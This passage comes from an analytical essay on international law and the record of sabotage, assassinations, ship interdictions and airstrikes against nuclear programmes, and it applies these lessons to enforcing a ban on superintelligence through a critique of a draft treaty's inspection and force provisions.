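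Sabotage with explosives is easier to classify, because a state that sets off a bomb inside another country's nuclear plant is using force. In April 2021 a blast destroyed the power supply at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and called the blast nuclear terrorism.

### Killing scientists

Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists, most of them linked to the nuclear programme. An ambush in November 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the head of Iran's former weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility at the time. In the war of June 2025, Israel openly killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

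Lawyers disagree about whether a single killing, which is grave in its effect but small in scale, counts as a use of force. Britain called the attempted murder of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 an unlawful use of force by Russia, and on that view the killing of a scientist by foreign agents would also be an unlawful use of force. Some lawyers reserve the term for something closer to a military operation and treat such a killing as a violation of sovereignty and human rights.

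In peacetime, killing the scientist is unlawful on either view, because a government may not kill someone who poses no immediate threat to life. A treaty could not change this. A government might consent to the destruction of its own equipment, but it cannot waive the right to life, which belongs to the scientist.

In wartime, soldiers are lawful targets, but civilians are only while they take a direct part in the fighting. On the prevailing view, designing weapons does not count as taking a direct part. Some lawyers would make an exception for a scientist whose knowledge could decide a war, as that of a few physicists might have in the 1940s. The same argument could make leading AI researchers lawful targets, which is a good reason to be wary of it.

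### Sabotage as a countermeasure

A government caught sabotaging a weapons programme might argue that the target broke the law first, but countermeasures against a breach may not involve force. That rules out bombing. It also rules out Stuxnet, if the Tallinn experts were right to classify it as a use of force, even though Iran was then defying Security Council resolutions that ordered it to stop enriching uranium.

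Milder disruption could qualify as a countermeasure. If a party to a ban on superintelligence began a forbidden training run, others might lawfully interrupt it by reversible means that caused no damage. They could not act before the breach, because anticipatory countermeasures are unlawful.

Covert sabotage is also hard to justify as a countermeasure, because a countermeasure has to press the target to comply. A laboratory that thinks its computers are failing by accident is under no pressure to obey a treaty. The sabotage may delay the project, but it is then prevention, which the law on countermeasures does not cover.

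### The plea of necessity

Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allows a state to plead necessity for an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. A state can make this plea even if nobody has broken the law, so it could in principle cover action against a state that has not joined the treaty.

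In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, and no government protested. The danger was obvious, and no other state had a vital interest in a wrecked tanker.

Germany accepts that necessity may sometimes permit active cyber operations when neither countermeasures nor self-defence is available, according to CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, a critique of the Tallinn Manual's approach, warns that the plea is open to abuse, especially in cyberspace, where events move fast.

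Suppose a government disables a foreign laboratory's computers because it believes the laboratory has a one-in-ten chance of building a superintelligence that would kill everyone. Human survival is clearly an essential interest, but the government would find it much harder to prove the peril.

The leading case on necessity is the International Court of Justice's judgment on the Danube dams. Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning the project, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that a peril involves risk, but held that a state must establish the peril objectively and cannot rely on fear of a possible one, so scientific uncertainty about the dams was not enough.

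Supporters of sabotage could reasonably reply that a one-in-ten chance of extinction is itself a grave peril, but experts' estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. The Commission tolerates some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the peril, and the state that acts is not the sole judge of whether it does. A shared scientific assessment would therefore support the plea much better than one government's estimate.

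The peril must also be imminent. In the dams case the Court said that a distant danger can qualify if its distance makes it no less "certain and inevitable". The Tallinn experts thought that a state with reliable intelligence of a coming cyber operation could act at its last chance to prevent it. Distance in time is therefore less of an obstacle than under the strict test for self-defence, but a distant peril must be nearly certain, and superintelligence could be both distant and uncertain.

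A state also cannot plead necessity if any lawful alternative would work, even one that costs more. In 2010, other governments could still impose sanctions on Iran or negotiate with it. To stop an AI project, they might be able to restrict exports or offer to halt their own work in exchange. Arimatsu and Schmitt require only that a reasonable state would have acted in the same way, not that the unlawful act be certain to succeed. Even so, disabling one laboratory would do little to protect humanity if several rivals were close behind it.

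The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the target state. The Commission's explanation suggests weighing the two states' interests, in which case survival would outweigh almost anything. Arimatsu and Schmitt reject such weighing once the harm is serious, however much more the acting state has at stake. The wording of Article 25 favours their reading. A saboteur could argue that no state has an essential interest in a project that would kill its own people, but this assumes the peril has already been proved.

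A state also loses the plea if it contributed substantially to the danger. This could bar the United States and China, the countries best able to sabotage each other's AI projects, from using the plea if their AI race had helped create the danger.

Even a government that met all these conditions might not be allowed to use force. The Commission says that Article 25 was not meant to cover conduct governed by the rules on force. Some of the Tallinn experts thought force was lawful only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Others would allow it in limited circumstances, because a state might otherwise have no remedy against a cyber operation that fell short of an armed attack. The first view fits the Charter better, because the Charter's limits on self-defence would mean little if a government could justify the same strike as a necessity. At most, a plea of necessity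 might excuse sabotage too mild to count as force, and the government responsible could still owe compensation.

### Searching ships with permission

States can also intercept weapon parts at sea. On the high seas, generally only a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has authority over it. Warships may board foreign ships suspected of piracy or slave trading, and ships without a nationality, among other exceptions, but there is no exception for ships carrying weapons of mass destruction.

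The United States ran into this limit in December 2002. Acting on American intelligence, a Spanish frigate stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea. Doubts about the ship's nationality gave Spain grounds to board it, and the boarding party found fifteen North Korean missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen then protested that it had bought the missiles. The White House let the ship go, conceding that it had "no clear authority to seize the shipment". *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström 2005) describes the case as an important reason for the initiative's creation.

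In May 2003 President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), under which governments cooperate to intercept weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials in transit. It has no secretariat and creates no new legal powers. Participants promise to use the powers they already have and, in the words of the PSI's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018), to "seriously consider providing consent" when others ask to search their ships. By June 2018, 105 states had endorsed the principles, but China was not among them.

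Getting a flag state's permission to board a moving ship can take too long, so the United States has signed boarding agreements in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) lists eleven agreements, including those with Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, the three largest registries by tonnage. The flag state typically has two hours to refuse a request. This form of advance consent is much safer than a clause allowing airstrikes, because the flag state can refuse each request. Permission to board does not always include permission to seize the cargo, and the PSI does not cover government ships and aircraft.

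The best-known seizure is that of the *BBC China*, a ship intercepted with centrifuge parts aboard before Libya decided to disarm. It belonged to a German company and flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. According to Ahlström, American and British officials asked the German government for help in October 2003, and the Germans asked the owner to divert the ship voluntarily to an Italian port. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States approached the owner, and DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* adds that an American warship escorted the vessel. In Taranto, officials searched the ship and confiscated several thousand components missing from its cargo list.

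The owner's consent made the diversion lawful, because nobody had to stop or board the ship by force on the high seas. Once the ship was in Taranto, Italy could search it under Italian law, as any state may do with a merchant ship in its port, and the undeclared cargo gave Italy grounds for seizure. Neither step needed Libya's agreement. A forced boarding at sea would have needed the consent of the flag state, Antigua and Barbuda, because a shipowner cannot waive the flag state's authority. The United States had no boarding agreement with Antigua and Barbuda until 2010.

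American officials presented the seizure as the PSI's first great success. But Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* reports that John Wolf, the State Department's senior nonproliferation official at the time of the seizure, said it was a separate operation that grew out of earlier efforts to track A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. The seizure is therefore good evidence that consensual interdiction can work, but not that the PSI made the difference. Participants keep most interceptions secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many would have happened without the PSI.

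Governments could use the same approach to intercept advanced chips bound for a forbidden AI project. Many chips travel by air, and a country may require a civilian cargo plane crossing its airspace to land for inspection, though it must not shoot at one that refuses. Inspections would not catch chips that a country made at home or had already installed.

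## What attacks on weapons programmes achieve

Governments that bomb or sabotage a weapons programme usually claim to have delayed it. An attack can do this by destroying equipment, material or expertise. It can also change how badly the target wants the weapon, and damage inspections and the treaty behind them, and these effects may matter more than the delay.

Nobody can directly observe the effects of an attack on a weapons programme, because each is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the attack. Suppose a country is six years from a bomb at its current pace, and an air raid destroys equipment that takes two years to replace, so the bomb is now eight years away. If the country's leaders respond by doubling the pace, they will have it in four years, two years sooner than if nobody had attacked. If they had been about to lose interest, the raid may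 have kept the programme going. A raid's effect on inspections is also hard to judge, because a government that shuts inspectors out afterwards might have done so anyway.

### Which programmes get attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of when states attack nuclear programmes. It covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use the bomb or otherwise become more aggressive.

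Case histories suggest that condemnation matters more than the statistics imply. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how India dropped plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, partly because officials feared condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel then bombed it alone.

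Attackers choose bitter enemies, and in Fuhrmann's survey every country without nuclear weapons that suffered a strike was undemocratic. Such governments might have pursued a bomb stubbornly whether or not anyone attacked them, so comparing bombed programmes with others is a poor way to judge the effect of bombing.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (January 2012) thought an attack on Iran less likely than the media implied, because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. The two countries fought directly in April and October 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. This fits well with the theory that direct conflict makes such an attack more likely, although it is only one case.

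### How much time attacks have bought

The same two scholars also studied 16 raids on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether attacks work. The wartime raids were the least effective, because attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the targets were. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and the plant lost only a few months' production after a large bombing raid the next year. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi nuclear plants survived because the United States did not know they existed.

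Peacetime attacks delayed the targeted programmes only modestly. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted just two such attacks since 1941, the Israeli raids on Osirak and al-Kibar, which is too few to support a general rule. Both Iraq and Syria had concentrated their work at one main site and relied on foreign suppliers. France stopped helping Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak raid.

The bombing of Syria's al-Kibar reactor is the strongest example in favour of such attacks. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, and a few years later Islamic State controlled that part of the country. But Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to hide them from the IAEA, and refused to let inspectors return after a single visit in 2008.

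The most successful raids came long before the target was close to building a bomb, when a claim of self-defence is weakest. A government that waits for stronger legal grounds will probably face a programme that is larger, more scattered and harder to destroy.

### What Osirak did to Iraq's programme

The argument over the Osirak raid is mostly about how it affected Iraq's resolve to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which reconstructs the programme's history from new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

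Her study described Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized", according to USC Dornsife. Her 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted the reactor for its know-how and did not plan to use it to make plutonium for bombs. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear centre, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. That article uses the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" for an attack that succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

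Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Amos Yadlin, a former Israeli general, wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed" after the attacks. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this misleading at best, because it leaves out Iraq's secret programme of the 1980s. A better defence is that Saddam might soon have wanted a bomb even without the raid, since he was at war with Iran, whose aircraft had already hit Osirak in 1980. He would then have had a working reactor and trained staff.

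Much therefore depends on whether Iraq could have used the reactor for weapons. France had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected any attempt to do so. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that declassified American documents strongly suggest the European builders had already contained the danger. The evidence favours Braut-Hegghammer's view of how the attack affected Iraq's resolve. The evidence on delay is less clear, because the 1991 war interrupted the secret programme before anyone could see how long it would have taken.

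### What sabotage did to Iran's programme

In 2013 Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, examined the IAEA's inspection reports and found that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the period when the Stuxnet malware was supposed to be wrecking its centrifuges. Stuxnet is usually considered a success because Iran lost about a thousand centrifuges, but Barzashka called the evidence of serious damage inconclusive. She argued that Iran may even have benefited by learning where its plants were vulnerable.

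Capacity might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so her figures cannot rule out a delay. American officials told The New York Times in 2012 that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but their government was widely believed to be responsible and had reason to exaggerate. Whatever the delay, Stuxnet did not drive IAEA inspectors out of Natanz, and researchers could debate its effects because the inspectors were still counting the centrifuges.

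Later sabotage seems to have hardened Iran's policy. Days after the ambush that killed the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering higher enrichment and less access for inspectors. Two days after the explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. But lawmakers had drafted the bill before the killing, and Iran was also trying to get American sanctions lifted, so sabotage was probably one of several causes.

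### The damage to Iran since June 2025

The strikes of June 2025 were much larger, and estimates of the damage vary greatly. Most come from governments that fought in the war.

| Who gave the estimate | When | Estimate | Role in the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked preliminary American intelligence report | June 2025 | A delay of a few months | Belligerent |
| President Trump and Prime Minister Netanyahu | June 2025 | Far greater damage; Trump said the sites were "obliterated" | Belligerents |
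| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Iran could be enriching again within months | None |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | A delay of one to two years | Belligerent |
| Esmail Kowsari, Iranian lawmaker | November 2026 | Centrifuges and 60 per cent uranium undamaged | Belligerent |

*Did the Attacks on Iran Succeed?* (Nephew, 2025) describes the leaked report as an estimate of breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Rebuilding a whole enrichment industry would take much longer, so some of the estimates are compatible. The leaked report deserves some extra weight because it contradicted its own government's public claims, but it was based on only days of studying the damage.

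Kowsari's claim about the centrifuges, reported in International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026), is hard to believe. Murphy reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running at the time. Kowsari may be right about the uranium. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already been through most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a small hidden plant could finish the job. Iran's missing stockpile therefore matters more than the damage to its plants.

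Grossi said in March 2026 that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The memorandum that the United States and Iran agreed in June would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to American officials quoted in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July, and the IAEA has still not located or measured the stockpile.

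The fighting that began in February 2026 brought more strikes on nuclear sites, which damaged entrance buildings at Natanz. The Arms Control Association found no evidence that Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat when the war started. It also reported that work had continued at sites the 2025 strikes had missed. Three days into the war, Grossi said the IAEA saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". This suggests that Iran did not rush to build a bomb after the 2025 strikes, but the evidence is not strong because his inspectors could not see the most important sites.

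### What the strikes did to inspections

The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that all three sites the United States bombed in June 2025 were under IAEA safeguards. On 12 June Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that day and the visit never took place. Seventeen months later, the Agency admitted that it did not know the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material", as quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

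In the same report, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It accepted that attacks on safeguarded sites had created an unprecedented situation, and suggested that inspectors return gradually. Press TV, an Iranian state television channel, reports in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) that Iran says normal inspections are "materially impracticable" during continuing aggression.

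The clearest documented harm from the strikes is that inspectors lost access to Iran's enriched uranium, which they could still measure until June 2025. Even the United States and its European allies now complain that the IAEA has "lost continuity of knowledge" of the stockpile. Iran might have restricted inspections without the strikes. It had already ended the agency's wider access in 2021 and removed monitoring cameras in 2022, and it announced the Isfahan plant in response to the IAEA Board's finding against it.

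### Iran's debate about leaving the treaty

On 20 September 2026, eleven days after the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw from the NPT (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the government to consider leaving (Press TV's *Iran's Assembly of Experts* (2026)). By then, members of parliament were also debating a change in nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

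Iran's leadership, not its parliament, decides whether to leave the treaty. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership made that decision, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). By early December Iran had not announced a withdrawal, and inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites.

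For two decades, Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the NPT. The threat is useful in negotiations, which were under way again in November, and state television has reason to publicise it. Still, the strikes gave supporters of withdrawal a better argument. Iran had accepted inspections as a party to the treaty, and two countries bombed the sites under inspection. One of these countries was a nuclear-armed state that had never joined the treaty.

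### Whether strikes teach states to hide, hurry or stop

Other governments can draw conflicting lessons from Iran. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that being close to a bomb did not protect Iran from major attacks, and that its security worsened between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. A government that accepts this could avoid starting a programme. It could also look at North Korea, which built a bomb and has not suffered such an attack, and decide to hide a programme until the weapon is ready.

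The American strategist Matthew Kroenig expects governments to stop pursuing illegal weapons programmes. He argued after the June 2025 strikes that leaders must now fear a devastating confrontation with the United States if they start one. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* quotes this argument and rejects it. Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that both sides may be right about different countries. States at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive, while those that can already make bomb material may speed up their programmes or move them underground. In 2011 she named Iran as a country where an attack could lead to a bomb sooner.

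Supporters of force can answer that repeated raids could suppress a programme indefinitely, if satellites, spies and aircraft can find and destroy each new plant before it produces much. CSIS's *Inside Trump's Strike on Iran's Nuclear Program*, which judged the 2025 strike probably right, expected Iran to back down when it faced overwhelming force. After the attack of February 2026, Iran instead fired missiles at American allies and blockaded the Strait of Hormuz.

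Iraq's nuclear programme between 1991 and 2003 is the best example of one that was never rebuilt after being attacked. American missiles hit a surviving enrichment plant in 1993. But inspectors worked in Iraq for most of the 1990s and UN sanctions restricted its trade, so bombing was not the only reason. The attacker must also remain willing to strike again. Salem (2026) reports in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that the Pentagon put the cost of the Iran war at 48.3 billion dollars by November 2026, and that after his party's heavy election losses, Trump signalled that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting.

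From outside, a programme that bombing has stopped can look the same as one that continues in secret. A full account of Iran's uranium and access to the Isfahan plant would help to tell them apart. The case for repeated strikes would be stronger if intelligence agencies kept finding new sites before they began enriching, and much weaker if an enrichment plant had run undetected for a year. The resolve of Iran's leaders is harder to judge, and may remain unclear until records or witnesses show when they discussed building a bomb and why they decided as they did.

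### Data centres as targets

A ban on superintelligence would face these problems too. The largest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts of electricity and need heavy cooling, so they are easier to find by satellite than a centrifuge plant, which uses little power and can fit inside a mountain. But satellites cannot show what the chips are computing, and a forbidden training run may take place in a building identical to one that houses an ordinary commercial service. Developers can also divide a run among several smaller sites.

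How long rebuilding takes depends on the supply of chips. A company with spare machines elsewhere could restart its work within days, whereas Iraq could not replace its Osirak reactor without France. A country that had to import new chips might wait years if exporters refused to sell. Bombing would therefore achieve most against countries already vulnerable to an embargo, and least against the United States or China.

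The greatest difference between nuclear and AI programmes is that an AI model is software. A strike on a nuclear plant can destroy or bury material that took years to make, but a trained model is a file that fits on a few hard drives. Once its owner has copied it elsewhere, destroying the data centre where it was trained does not destroy the model. Even if a strike interrupts training, another site can usually continue from a saved copy. If better methods reduce the computing power needed for training, an attacker would also have to find smaller and smaller facilities.

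A strike could still help if it came early, while the project depended on one large site and chips it could not replace. But the other parties could lose their inspectors as a result. They would need inspectors even more than the IAEA does, because only someone with access to the machines could tell whether the work had stopped or moved.

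## The enforcement clause proposed for a treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would let its parties sabotage, seize or bomb AI projects that break a ban on superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The researchers offer the text as an illustration for future negotiators and accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

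The ban works mainly by limiting computing power. Scher and colleagues measure training runs, the computations that produce AI models, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded the proposed cap of 10^24, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Owners would also have to use a monitored facility for any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

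Enforcement depends on a presumption in Article II. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody can show beforehand that a particular training run will produce one. Unauthorised development that exceeds the limits therefore "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A company that trained an ordinary chatbot slightly above the limits would fall under the same presumption as one trying to build a superintelligence.

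### From suspicion to force

Article X relies heavily on what governments find out for themselves. Parties may watch one another with satellites and other remote sensing, and must offer asylum to whistleblowers who report hidden chips or secret training. Any party can request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council approves it, the suspected country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. In the meantime, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year, far more than the three or seven that the superpowers argued over in 1963.

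Under Article XI, a party accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

Article XII covers Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them against any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, if it has "credible evidence" of a forbidden project under way or about to start. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in emergencies and other time-sensitive situations. The acting government must publish a statement naming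 its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not use the operation to overthrow a regime or take territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

A party may strike without the Council's recommendation. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The 1960 treaty on Cyprus had the same weakness.

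The deadlines may still be too long to protect the treaty's limits. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint. At half speed they would need 56 hours, well short of five days. A government that wanted to skip sanctions could therefore often call the situation time-sensitive.

But a run that passes the cap is still far from producing a superintelligence. A run a thousand times larger, of 10^27 FLOP, would take the same 10,000 chips more than three years at full speed, though 100,000 chips could finish it in about four months. Nobody knows what size of run would be fatal. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Further training of a powerful existing model could be quicker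 still, so they set a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for such training. Even so, there would usually be time for inspection and diplomacy if a modest cluster were caught just above the cap.

### Why the draft mentions force at all

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave force unmentioned, as similar agreements often do. They mention it explicitly because they think the ban depends on deterrence, and a government is easier to deter if it knows what will happen if it breaks the ban. They are thinking especially of leaders who wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. Writing the power to use force into the treaty also lets the drafters restrict it.

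The restrictions are an advantage. The American government changed its explanation several times during the 2026 war with Iran, and a duty to publish the targets and the conditions for stopping would have made that harder. But publishing a threat to strike would be unlawful wherever the strike itself would be.

The commentary on Article XII cites Stuxnet, Operation Desert Fox and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. Scher and colleagues use precedents to show that a mechanism is feasible. These cases show that governments sometimes attack weapons programmes, but no treaty authorised the attacks, and all three are hard to defend in law.

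### Who could block an inspection

The Executive Council would begin with the United States and China as its only members and could add others later. It could approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, and the draft has no rule that a member must stand aside when it is the suspect. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres. Consensus also governs the Council's other active decisions, so either could block a finding that its own strike had been unnecessary.

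Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, three quarters of its council must vote to stop an inspection, but under the draft a single Council member can stop one. The draft also requires the inspected country to approve the inspectors.

As drafted, the treaty requires both the United States and China to agree to an inspection of either country. Each would also run its own verification programme and receive everything that the treaty's technical body collected. A veto of an inspection would therefore be a warning in itself, but the treaty would give the other government few ways to respond. The Council could not find a violation without the suspected government's vote, which would leave sanctions or a Protective Action. The draft would allow a strike without any other government's agreement.

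*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the Council 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. A majority can order an inspection, so a suspected state could not block one alone. *Article XII* also requires the Council to report on each Protective Action to a conference of all the parties. The drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law", but their voting rule is the better safeguard against a guilty member.

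The 15-seat version might also keep the United States and China out, because eight other governments could send inspectors into their military data centres. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to have an outsized say in any agreement, and built the Council around them. A compromise would let either country order an inspection of the other, which would make it easier to establish the facts. Both would have to approve a strike, which would make it harder to start a war.

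### The legal premises of Article XII

Article XII rests on four premises. Two concern self-defence, and the others concern what parties may do to one another and to outsiders.

| Premise | Against a party | Against a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence triggers self-defence under Article 51 | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| A treaty can declare that it does | Only as the parties' own view; the Charter still prevails | No effect |
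| Parties can give up reprisals | Mostly holds | Does not apply |
| Parties can strike a forbidden project | Only if advance consent is valid | Fails without the Security Council |

**Building superintelligence as an armed attack.** Supporters can argue that if scale and effects decide what counts as an armed attack, building superintelligence qualifies, because no effect could be graver than human extinction. One objection is that an AI developer has not decided to attack anyone, and even the last-window reading of self-defence requires such a decision. Supporters have a good reply, because if a superintelligence would kill everyone whatever its makers wanted, the decision to build it would be the last one that any human could reverse.

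The argument still has to fit the idea of an attack by one state on another. In its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had specifically aimed at American ships. A company that trains a model for profit is not aiming at anybody, and the harm would come from a machine that no government had ordered to attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan 2026) discusses intention and causation, and defenders of Article XII would have to address both. Causation may be the harder problem, because lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack has to be intentional.

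Evidence is a bigger problem. The draft's preamble states that superintelligence would kill everyone, but its drafters report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around ten per cent. That estimate is about AI progress in general and is little help in judging a particular training run. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky adds that such percentages express personal confidence, because there are no past cases from which to calculate odds (Gunitsky 2026, *We're all going to die?*). A ten per cent chance may be an excellent reason for a ban, but a government claiming self-defence needs evidence about the project it wants to bomb, and the presumption in Article II does not provide it.

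The self-defense claim would be much stronger if an AI system were already disabling other countries' power grids, or if a government had clear evidence that one was about to, because the defenders would then be responding to an actual or imminent attack. They would still have to show that the state hosting the system was responsible for the attack, or justify using force on that state's territory for some other reason.

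Article XII cites the right of self-defence and states that it "may require pre-emptive actions". Under the Vienna Convention, a later agreement can guide the interpretation of a treaty if it is between the parties to that treaty. The UN Charter has 193 parties, so an agreement among only some of them cannot settle the meaning of Article 51 for the rest.

A declaration by nearly every state would carry more weight. The UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression by consensus in 1974, and the International Court of Justice later used part of it in the Nicaragua case to explain what counts as an armed attack. Supporters of a ban could seek a similar resolution on superintelligence. The resolution would not amend the UN Charter, but it would show how governments interpreted the Charter.

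Without such support, the declaration adds little. If Article 51 already covers an AI project, states can defend themselves without Article XII. If it does not, the parties cannot extend Article 51 to people outside the treaty by agreeing among themselves.

A government can waive its own legal claims, so the parties may validly promise not to answer a proper Protective Action with sanctions. They also agree not to treat one as aggression, but this cannot bind outsiders or the Security Council, which decides for itself whether an act of aggression has occurred. The promises also would not cover a strike that went beyond what the treaty allowed. A party whose power station burned down along with its data centre could argue that the attack was disproportionate and that its promise no longer applied. Under the treaty, the Executive Council decides such disputes, but an attacker that is a member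 of the Council has a veto.

To justify striking a project in a state that is party to the treaty, the coalition would have to rely on that state's advance consent, which may not survive a later refusal. It could not use that argument against a non-party. Article I declares that non-parties may not have AI chips capable of leading to superintelligence. The coalition can act on this by refusing to sell them chips, but the declaration cannot legally bind them.

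The Security Council could adopt a resolution forbidding superintelligence projects everywhere, and another authorising force against a particular project. The first would be similar to Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. If the United States and China both supported these resolutions, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. However, the draft treaty lists an appeal to the Council only as one possible step before force, and a party could skip it in an emergency.

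### What happens to a party that leaves

Article XV allows a party to withdraw on 12 months' notice, four times as long as the NPT requires. During that year, the party must hand over its larger groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or disable them permanently, under the coalition's supervision. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

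The duty to remove the chips is the more useful part, because a country that had complied would have little left to bomb, and the Vienna Convention lets a treaty specify that some duties survive withdrawal. But supervision could fail in the most important case, a withdrawal by the United States or China. Either country would presumably keep its seat on the Executive Council during the year after giving notice, and could veto decisions about its own disarmament.

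The clause that keeps a state exposed to force after it withdraws is much weaker. Article XV itself calls such a state a "non-Party", and the coalition has no legal right to use force against non-Parties. Scher and colleagues cite the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT, but those sanctions did not authorise an attack.

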